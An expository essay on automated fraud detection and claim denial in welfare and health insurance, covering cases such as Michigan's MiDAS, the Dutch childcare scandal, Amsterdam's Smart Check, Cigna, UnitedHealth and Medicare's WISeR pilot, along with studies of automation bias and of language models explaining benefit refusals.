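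Denmark uses a model based partly on nationality to find people who have moved abroad while still drawing benefits. Amnesty International found that 90 percent of the cases opened because of the model were not fraud (Fortune, 2024).

Flags can be useful even when most of them are wrong. At the costs used earlier, reviewing all 585 flagged claims would cost 29,250, while approving them all would cost 90,000 because 90 are fraudulent. Denying them all would cost 1,980,000 because 495 honest people would lose their benefit. The model produces the 495 false flags, but the agency decides whether each one leads to a phone call, a home visit or a debt. When such a system goes wrong, it helps to assess the accuracy of the flags separately from what officials did with them.

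### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It looked for differences between what employers reported and what claimants had declared. According to an early ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the system spread a person's quarterly income evenly over the weeks, even if the person had truthfully reported no income in some of them. Robodebt later made the same mistake by spreading income evenly over fortnights.

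*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 opinion from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes what happened after a mismatch. MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply if they had chosen email and 14 if they used the post. If they did not reply in time, the agency's decision tree treated them as having knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Some of the multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant wrote that any false information was unintentional. The program could not determine intent. MiDAS then sent notices demanding the overpaid money and a penalty of up to four times that amount. If people did not appeal within 30 days or pay, the state took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

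Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case because a former employer said that she had left voluntarily. MiDAS posted the questionnaire to her online account, and she did not respond. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted that she had sometimes deleted the agency's emails, because she was no longer seeking benefits. Her failure to respond was very weak evidence that she had lied, since she had probably just stopped reading her messages.

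The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the ones that nobody had appealed. According to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), it reversed 85 percent of 40,195 findings made by the computer alone and 44 percent of 22,589 findings in which an investigator had been involved, about 44,000 in total. An often-quoted error rate of 93 percent, reported by the Associated Press (2017), comes from an earlier, partial review of 22,427 cases.

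Most of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not meant to deceive anyone. MiDAS had therefore often correctly flagged a problem with the claim. The agency then falsely accused these people of fraud because it had written a decision tree that inferred intent from an unanswered form. Many of the flags were also wrong. Partway through the review of cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) counted averaged wages as a factor in 72 percent of the reversals. That count covers fewer cases than the final one, and a single case could involve both averaged wages and a wrong inference of intent.

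Cases with an investigator were reversed less often, which suggests that people helped, though the agency may have sent them a different kind of case. Their help was limited because they used the same decision trees. An investigator who applies a tree that treats silence as fraud will reach the same result as the computer.

The agency had received better advice. CSG, a consulting company, suggested that MiDAS should only recommend a decision and that an examiner should review it. But under its proposal an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, so agreeing would have been easier. CSG also proposed averaging earnings when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures, and told the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. According to a 2021 ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, Steven Geskey,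 a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud decision trees and that nobody acted on his advice.

Michigan has since prohibited fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer. The agency refunded more than $20.8 million after its review. In January 2024 a state court approved a further $20 million settlement (Michigan Attorney General, 2024) for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). But in Cahoo's own federal lawsuit, an appeals court held in 2023 that two of the agency's supervisors were immune, because the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, reproduced by FindLaw).

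### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities used a model to score childcare benefit applications by the risk that they contained mistakes, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Citizenship doesn't show whether an applicant has filled in her childcare hours correctly, so including it raised or lowered people's scores for a reason unconnected with anything they had done.

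Dutch officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Families went into debt, some fell into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The figure counts accusations by the authorities, so it does not measure how often the model's scores were wrong. A high score meant that an application might contain a mistake. Establishing fraud also required showing that the parent had meant to deceive, the same step that Michigan skipped.

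Some of the discrimination came from inspectors rather than the model. They used records of Dutch citizens' second nationality when deciding which families to investigate, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021). The tax office should have deleted these records in January 2014 but still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million, partly for using the data unnecessarily in its automatic risk classification, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of such penalties.

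The authority fined the tax office another €3.7 million for keeping a blacklist of possible fraudsters. The office had no legal basis for the list, and much of the information was wrong, so innocent people were listed as suspects, according to the EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'*. WTOP (2022) reported that an internal investigation found managers had told staff to treat nationality and appearance as signs of fraud risk. A more accurate model would not have protected parents from officials working under those instructions, and removing citizenship from the model would have ended only one of several ways nationality affected who came under suspicion.

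### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department knew this history when it began to design its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers read every application for welfare and send suspicious ones to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted a model to take over the initial screening so that investigators could look into fewer people and find more errors among them. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

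Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model that shows how each fact affects the score. Applications with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee then checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and a third made the decision.

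Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compared how the algorithm's first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse, a group of investigative journalists, designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
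| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse under the model on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the fourth, because flags on them were more likely to be wrong. If the groups' applications contain errors at different rates, no adjustment can make all four measures equal unless the model never flags a sound application. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, with 100 faulty applications in the first and 200 in the second. In both groups, a model flags 90 percent of the faulty applications and 5 percent of the sound ones. Then 45 of the 135 flags in the first group are wrong (33 percent), compared with 40 of 220 in the second (18 percent).

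The city chose the second measure in the table, so that each group would bear the same share of unjustified investigations. It then reweighted the past cases used to train the model. Faulty applications counted for more if the applicant had a Western nationality and for less if the applicant had a non-Western one. The city did the reverse for sound applications. In tests, the two groups now had almost the same share of wrong flags. The model also seemed about 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

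In 2023 the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others. Some of this may be chance, since so few applications would have produced fairly few wrong flags in each group. Lighthouse Reports could not explain the reversal.

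The model flagged too many applicants because its probabilities were badly calibrated. The city had trained it on 3,400 past investigations, and officials had judged more than half of those cases worth investigating. Among applicants in general, caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent. For a rough calculation, suppose half the training cases were positive. A score of 0.56 then means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27, among those cases. If only 7 percent of real applications are positive and nothing else has changed, those odds must be multiplied by 0.07/0.93, which gives about 0.096, or a probability of 9 percent. To flag only applications with a true probability of at least 56 percent, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

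The city was therefore in a better position than Michigan. Its model made many mistakes, but a mistaken flag led to an unnecessary investigation, not an automatic accusation. An investigation can still do harm by delaying money that someone needs for food. Before the trial, the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on welfare, had objected that checking everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Its members had persuaded the city to remove age from the model, but they wanted it to abandon the project.

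Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the trial in November 2023. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Its managers wanted another year to improve the model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought it could not be repaired, because a model that is fair to migrants and to women may still be unfair to migrant women. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Amnesty International (2026) has since published legal and scientific arguments for people who want to challenge risk profiling.

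Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers. During the project it had also tested their decisions for bias, which agencies rarely do, and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on caseworker bias, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

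## Human sign-off in health insurance

Doctors who work for American health insurers mostly see the requests that software or a nurse has not approved, and much of their job is to sign denials. Prior authorization, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay, usually works this way. Amsterdam's caseworkers, by contrast, read every welfare application.

### How a request reaches a doctor

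Suppose a doctor wants to give a patient a steroid injection for back pain. The clinic sends the insurer the procedure code, the diagnosis code and the patient's notes. Software or a nurse compares them with the insurer's criteria, which might require that the pain has lasted several weeks and that physiotherapy has failed. If everything matches, the insurer approves the request, sometimes within seconds. Otherwise, it may ask for more documents or pass the file to a medical director, a doctor it employs, who can approve the request or sign a denial. The patient's doctor can then send more evidence, argue the case by telephone or appeal.

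In a 2024 survey of large health insurers, 37 percent said they used AI for prior authorization and 44 percent for deciding claims, according to Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*. They see a good case for automating clear approvals because most requests are approved, so patients would get treatment sooner and doctors would have more time for difficult files.

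The case for keeping a doctor on the denials is that the two errors differ in gravity. A wrongful approval usually costs money, while a wrongful denial can leave someone in pain or let a disease progress. If a review costs 50 and a wrongful denial 100,000, the threshold for denying automatically (R/D) falls to a 0.05 percent chance that the claim is valid, or one in 2,000. It is hard to believe that anyone can calibrate a model of medical necessity that finely, so a flat ban on automatic denials loses very little. (Approvals can hurt patients too, if the treatment is an operation they didn't need.)

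Human sign-off prevents wrongful denials only if the doctor finds the mistakes. Suppose 1,000 proposed denials include 200 wrong ones, each costing 4,000. A doctor who reads the files and catches 80 percent of the wrong denials prevents 640,000 of harm, while one who catches 5 percent prevents 40,000. In either case, the insurer can show a regulator 1,000 files with a doctor's decision on them. An insurer could measure how well a doctor catches mistakes by slipping requests that should be approved into the proposed denials and counting how many the doctor approves.

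### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes how Cigna's doctors signed off on denials through a program called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The program handles bills for treatment that has already happened. It checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the test justified. If it is not, the program passes the claim to a medical director to deny. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors signed denials in batches of 50 without opening the files.

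Cigna replied that the press had misrepresented PxDx, which it described as a simple sorting tool that matches codes, uses no AI and helps it pay doctors faster. It also pointed out that the patients had already had their tests, so PxDx did not stop anyone getting care. That is a fair correction to accounts that treat PxDx as prior authorization, though a patient may still have to pay for the test.

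Whether 1.2 seconds is too short depends on what the doctor was supposed to decide. If a contract said that Cigna pays for a test only with certain diagnoses, a doctor would add nothing to a comparison of codes. But if the contract covers whatever is medically necessary, the list of diagnoses is only a proxy, and somebody has to look for patients whose reason for the test isn't on it, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. PxDx therefore seems to have applied a fixed rule and added a doctor's signature because the contract set a standard that requires judgment.

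Patients argued similarly in a California class action that their plans promised a medical director's judgement on what was medically necessary. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling is not a finding that Cigna did what the patients say. The 1.2-second figure comes from reporters who saw company records, and is better supported than most of the lawsuit's allegations.

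### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The other well-known dispute is about nH Predict, a program that estimates how many days an old person leaving hospital will need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. It makes the estimate by comparing them with about six million earlier patients. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, used it for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal health insurance for older and disabled Americans.

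In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They alleged that the company stopped paying for care when the period forecast by its tool ended, overriding the patients' own doctors, and that the tool had an error rate of 90 percent. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and very few patients appealed, so it doesn't measure how often the forecasts were wrong. UnitedHealth says that the forecast is a guide to the care a patient may need and that it doesn't use the tool to make coverage decisions. It says those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

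Reporting by Ross and Herman (2023) for the medical news site STAT casts doubt on the description of the program as a "guide". They found that managers had set employees a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is a margin of about five hours. Employees can formally disagree with the program, but doing so counts against them at their next performance review.

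A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The figures come from the insurer's own data, but they do not establish that the nH Predict algorithm caused the increase.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the families' seven claims and kept two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. The judge did not rule on whether a program made them instead, and the families can try to prove that it did.

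### When the recommendation is wrong

Even a doctor with enough time and no target to meet may go along with a program's mistake. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence points against it.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the usual scale of suspicion for cancer, with a suggested grade for each from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

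| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. They could check the suggestion against the image, while a doctor signing a batch of denials has less evidence in view.

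Showing reviewers the program's reasons may not help them catch its errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to work out from case descriptions why patients could not breathe properly. Without help, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also showed which parts of the X-ray it had relied on, their accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without help, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. In some cases the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians.

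Experiments with officials have had a different result. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction about an employee's performance and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert. In the second experiment, ordinary citizens followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whichever source they were told it came from. The civil servants did not do this, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had recently made them wary.

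These findings are compatible, because the Dutch study compares two sources of advice and people may defer too much to both. If so, an insurer that replaced its software with a nurse who recommended denials would have much the same problem.

The most encouraging evidence for human review comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a program scores the risk to each child. A technical fault had made some of the displayed scores wrong. Call workers followed those scores less often than correct ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override a recommendation to investigate. They had talked to the caller and could look at the family's records, so they had reasons to doubt a score that the program had not taken into account.

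Nobody in these studies was signing denials for an insurer, and their tasks differ too much to apply any one figure to insurance. But the hotline workers' advantage suggests what to look for. Mello and colleagues worry about AI that assembles the file for a medical reviewer, because a summary written around a proposed denial may settle the reviewer's view in advance. A doctor who reads only that summary is in a position closer to the radiologists' than to the hotline workers'. Mello and colleagues recommend that insurers attest that a professional assesses complex requests without an AI summary or a recommendation to deny, even if this saves less time.

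### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, had rarely required prior authorization. On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which administers it, began requiring a review of 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. They include epidural steroid injections, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds, which CMS considers prone to waste or fraud. The pilot, called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), should run until the end of 2031. It could affect about 6.4 million people, according to *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026). Each state has its own private contractor, which CMS encourages to use AI.

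A clinic can send its request to the contractor, directly or through the regional office that pays Medicare's bills. The contractor then affirms the request or declines to affirm it, according to a Senate document of May 2026 on Congress.wiki (2026). Medicare will generally pay the claim after an affirmation and will refuse it after a "non-affirmation". A clinic can also skip the request, treat the patient and submit the bill for review, at the risk of not being paid. If Medicare refuses to pay for a procedure, it will also refuse or claw back payment for linked services, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

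A licensed clinician must decide every non-affirmation. Virtix Health, the Washington contractor, writes in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that AI may approve a request but cannot refuse one. Patients can't easily tell whether this is so. Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle who finds it painful to unload the dishwasher. Medicare refused him an epidural injection three times, and after the third refusal he came to believe that AI had made the decision. If a contractor's doctor signed the refusals, as the rules require, the signature did not reassure him. An engineer quoted anonymously in Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* claims instead that CMS employees make the final determinations.

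#### What a denial earns

The regional offices that process Medicare's claims recover the cost of their reviews, while WISeR's contractors receive a share of the spending they prevent, up to 20 percent according to Terzo. If an injection would have cost Medicare $1,000 and the share is 20 percent, the contractor earns $200 for a denial that stands and nothing for an approval. Contractors lose the fee when a patient wins an appeal, but appeals are rare. If patients appealed one denial in ten and won four in five of those appeals, the contractor would still earn an average of $184 per denial.

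CMS also adjusts the fee for quality, including the speed and accuracy of decisions. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that obtained CMS's records through a lawsuit, found that low scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent. In the example, a contractor with the worst score would still receive about $166 per denial. EFF concludes that the scheme rewards contractors for refusing care.

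A CMS spokesperson told KFF Health News that contractors "are prohibited from compensation arrangements tied to denial rates" and that several safeguards remove any incentive to refuse appropriate care. A contractor's fee does not depend on the percentage of requests it denies, but for the same set of requests, it earns more for each additional denial that stands. The safeguards would have to outweigh that incentive, and a 10 percent cut does not. Insurers have a similar incentive, since they collect the premium whether or not they pay for the injection. But their customers can leave, whereas WISeR's contractors answer to CMS.

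#### Backlogs and denials

EFF published about 1,000 pages of records in September 2026, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced over 800 more on 27 October. The second batch contains letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. Hanson summarises the letters for Newsweek in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

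| Contractor | What CMS wrote | The contractor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days; the limit was three | It took full responsibility and had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters at all | It had joined about a month late; the faults were technical and did not affect clinical review |
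| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal had missed an extended deadline; CMS threatened to withhold pay | None in the release |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of denials raised questions | None in the release |

One request in the September records had gone unanswered for 83 days. Virtix says on its website that its average response time fell from a peak of 8.97 days to 0.51 days by the eleventh week. But in an April survey, 16 Washington hospitals said that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. Senator Cantwell's office, which is critical of the program, published the survey in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*. Both claims could be right if Virtix times each submission separately. A patient like Magnuson, whose doctors applied three times,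 might get three quick answers and still wait for weeks while the clinic gathers more documents.

Contractors denied thousands of requests, but the exact number is uncertain. EFF says two contractors refused more than 20,000 in the first three months, while Terzo, using the same release, counts 5,944 by two contractors. EFF also found that Virtix refused more requests than it approved.

A high denial rate could mean that a contractor is refusing good requests, or that CMS was right to suspect waste in these services. According to AASM, an association of sleep doctors, EFF's legal complaint cites a Washington Post analysis in which 62 percent of requests in Texas succeeded at first and 84 percent after human review, compared with 92 percent in Medicare Advantage. If "at first" means before a person had looked, reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that reached them, so they were not simply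 signing off on refusals. The 16 percent that still failed is within the range of newer figures from the research organisation KFF. News Radio 610's *Insurer Denials Rise In Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, And Obamacare Plans* (2026) reports that private plans in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the subsidised insurance markets refused between 12 and 18 percent of standard requests last year. Washington State's figures look much worse, and an average across the six states would hide that.

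Clinics have reported harm. In a March survey about Innovaccer, one clinic described patients calling in tears because their procedures had been delayed, and another reported three patients crying at the bedside while they waited for spinal treatment. These accounts are first-hand, but people with complaints are more likely to fill in a feedback form. Nobody has yet matched the refused or delayed requests with what happened to the patients, and Hanson points out that CMS's letters do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care. To find out, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of denials, and someone would have to follow those patients for some months.

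A count of denials misses some of the harm, because patients whose requests are approved can also be burdened by the process. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who had driven two and a half hours every quarter for an epidural. In February, his clinic told him on arrival that he now needed approval, so he had to come back and spent ten hours on the road for one injection.

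#### Congress and the auditors

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that CMS's founding document for the pilot effectively gave the contractors the power to decide some Medicare claims, as Hanson reports. It also found that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress before it took effect. These findings concern procedure rather than the quality of the contractors' decisions, though they are in some tension with CMS's position that WISeR leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged.

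The Senate voted 46 to 50 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. In June, a Republican-led House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but the spending bill containing the ban stalled, and the temporary law that Congress passed instead left WISeR running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so the next spending bill could include a ban, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. CMS may also add services to the pilot. A planning document from June 2025 mentions cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances, for which a three-day wait would be much more harmful than it is for a knee procedure.

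### Green's objection to human oversight

Critics of WISeR ask whether its clinicians have the time and authority to overrule the software, and CMS answers that clinicians make every decision not to pay. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks exchanges like this are part of the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require a person to supervise a program. Some forbid decisions made solely by computer, some require that an official be able to overrule the program, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

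Green first argues from empirical evidence that people are bad at the job these policies give them. They defer to wrong advice and override right advice, and neither training nor explanations have reliably fixed this. Green's second argument is that requiring supervision that doesn't work still makes a program look safe, so an agency can adopt one it could not otherwise have defended. When something goes wrong, the official who signed takes the blame, and the managers who bought the program and set the workload avoid it. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show by experiment that the proposed supervision works, and submit the case for public approval before they start.

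The hotline workers in Allegheny County are a good counterexample to the first argument in its general form, because they show that people can catch a program's mistakes when they have information the program lacks. Green could answer that this supports his demand for evidence in advance, since a county that had tested its call workers would have had evidence to present. He seems to be right about WISeR. EFF asked CMS for any tests of the contractors' software for accuracy or bias. The main records listed on EFF's case page include quality measures and audit procedures, but no results of such tests.

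The second argument is weaker, at least for private insurers. A requirement that a doctor decide gives patients something to enforce. The legal claims that survived against Cigna and UnitedHealth rest on promises that clinicians would judge each case, and without those promises the patients would have had much less to sue over. Even an ineffective safeguard can therefore help in court, though only after the harm and only for patients who find a lawyer. The requirement would be more useful if insurers had to publish how long reviewers spend on a file and how often they reverse a proposed denial, because a figure like 1.2 seconds would then become public without a leak.

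### Software that only says yes

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation insures everyone in the country against injuries, regardless of fault. It receives roughly two million claims a year and accepts nearly all of them. Since 2018, a program has estimated how likely each new claim is to qualify and immediately accepted the straightforward ones. The rest go to an employee, and the corporation says the program never declines a claim.

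Under this design, no claimant can lose because of the program alone. The program's mistakes are wrongful approvals, and the corporation can count them and calculate their cost. Staff may still be suspicious of a claim because the program did not approve it. Experiments on automation bias give some reason to expect people to treat the lack of approval as a recommendation against the claim and follow it.

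Virtix has the same design on paper, but it refused more requests than it approved. Allowing software only to approve requests doesn't limit how many people a contractor refuses or how long they wait. New Zealand's corporation runs a scheme in which almost every claim succeeds, and it doesn't pay its staff a share of the amounts they decline. WISeR began with services that CMS suspected were wasteful, and it gave contractors a share of the amounts they declined.

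Ohio ended up with automatic approval of every request without planning to. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve all requests until it was. But in March, clinics there were complaining that they had waited more than six weeks for the tracking number that a request needs. Delays like these make automatic approval much less useful.

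American insurers have promised faster approvals too. In June 2025 their trade associations pledged to require prior authorization for fewer services and, in 2027, to issue at least 80 percent of electronic approvals in real time. Doctors would continue to review refusals made on clinical grounds. Yaver (2026) notes in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that CMS announced WISeR within days of celebrating this pledge.

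The 80 percent refers only to approved requests that arrive with all the necessary documents. If insurers refuse 12 to 18 of every 100 requests, 80 percent of the other 82 to 88 would get an immediate answer. That is 66 to 70 patients, or fewer if some requests were incomplete. Tahir reports that Humata, the WISeR contractor in Oklahoma, advertises an "immediate yes" in 88 percent of cases in which the clinical data supports one. Both figures leave out the people who are likely to wait longest.

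Cheaper reviews could also lead insurers to require prior authorization more often. Mello and colleagues mention the fear that AI will enlarge a flawed process in this way. Suppose a scan costs $300 and an insurer expects to refuse one request in ten. Requiring authorization then saves an average of $30 per request, before the cost of review. That isn't worthwhile if each review costs $50, but it is if software lowers the average to $5. The software would approve nine in ten of these scans at once, but the clinic would still have to send in notes for all of them.

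## Denial notices, appeals and hidden errors

After an insurer or benefit office refuses a claim, the claimant has to work out from a letter whether the refusal was a mistake. Suppose an agency refuses Ana Silva a benefit because payroll records show she earned 1,980 in March. If the letter mentions only "the income condition", she can do little except guess. If it gives the amount, the employer and the month, she may see that the wages belong to another Ana Silva. To judge whether the agency applied the rule properly, she also needs to know that the limit on earnings in March was 1,500. And she needs every ground for the refusal, or she may win her appeal on income and then lose the benefit for another reason.

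Since January 2026, federal rules have required many American insurers to give specific reasons when they refuse prior authorization, according to California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six Year High*. Those reasons can still be incomplete. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) explains that insurers may record grounds for denial one after another. For example, an insurer might refuse a bill because a misspelled name doesn't match any patient, then refuse the corrected bill because the plan never covered the treatment.

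### One true reason out of two

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested how language models explain benefit refusals. In one case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Federal rules exclude families with net assets above $100,000 and, separately, families that own a home they could live in. This family fails both tests. Gemma 4 12B, a small model, received the rules and the application. It correctly wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation, but it did not mention the home. A family that acted on this explanation would bring its assets under $100,000, reapply and be refused again because of the home.

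Arunkumar shows when this must happen. A ground is a set of facts that is enough for a refusal whatever the other facts are. The grounds here are {assets} and {home}. To be approved, an applicant must change at least one fact in every ground, since any ground left unchanged is still enough for a refusal. Naming one ground therefore helps only if it shares a fact with each of the others. When the grounds share no facts, as here, naming only one never tells the applicant enough to get approved.

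Overlapping grounds are easier to deal with. Suppose a city refuses heating grants to hostel residents whose rent includes heating, and also to hostel residents who arrived less than six months ago. Someone refused on both grounds can remove both by moving to an ordinary flat, so a letter that gives either ground in full includes a fact worth changing. Similarly, a claimant who appeals has to disprove at least one fact in every ground, and proving that they don't live in a hostel would do that for both.

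Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs. Three covered American food aid, public housing and student aid, and four covered access to computer systems. In six of the seven, among refusals with several grounds, no single true reason was enough in 95 to 100 percent of cases. These percentages count every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't describe real applicants. In the seventh, all the grounds involved the user's role, and any one of them was enough.

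Twenty models then wrote 141,750 explanations. For refusals with several grounds, the share of explanations that mentioned enough facts to make approval possible ranged from 23 to 70 percent across the 11 smallest models. It was 44 to 97 percent for the four mid-sized models and 92 to 99 percent for the five frontier models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The frontier models' average fell to 84 percent for refusals with four or more grounds.

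Those scores are generous because an explanation passes if changing the facts it mentions in some way would lead to approval, even if it never specifies the change. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the applicant, following their concrete advice worked in only 8 to 56 percent of cases.

Checking whether the stated reasons are true does not show whether acting on them could lead to approval. Given one explanation that could lead to approval and one that couldn't, a truth check ranked the better one higher 49 percent of the time, which is about chance. When Arunkumar instead asked a language model, GPT-6 Luna, whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved, the model ranked such pairs correctly 97 percent of the time.

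Some simple fixes helped. Adding one sentence that told the model to name every rule behind the refusal raised the scores of 14 of the 15 small and mid-sized models by 14 to 61 percentage points. Letting four of these models reason before answering raised their scores from 40–77 percent to 89–99 percent. Asking three small models what the applicant should change made almost no difference, but they averaged 95 percent when the prompt listed every ground for refusal, computed from the rules. A model does much worse when it has to explain a decision without seeing the rules. Gemma 4 31B scored 100 percent on public housing with the rules and 15 percent without them.

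An agency that uses a rule engine can compute the grounds itself if the program keeps checking conditions after the first one fails, though the letter might then be long. Arunkumar notes that American credit regulations advise lenders that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. But if a refusal has five independent grounds, a letter that lists four omits one that is enough to get the next application refused. The letter should at least mention that there are more. Some applicants also need to be told that nothing they can change would help, for instance when citizenship is the obstacle. Arunkumar did not test whether models' output includes this.

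The main experiment called for explanations of two to four sentences for an internal log, which encourages brevity, and it used simplified versions of the real rules. No applicants read the explanations, so the study does not show how many people would have been misled.

### Appeals and reversals

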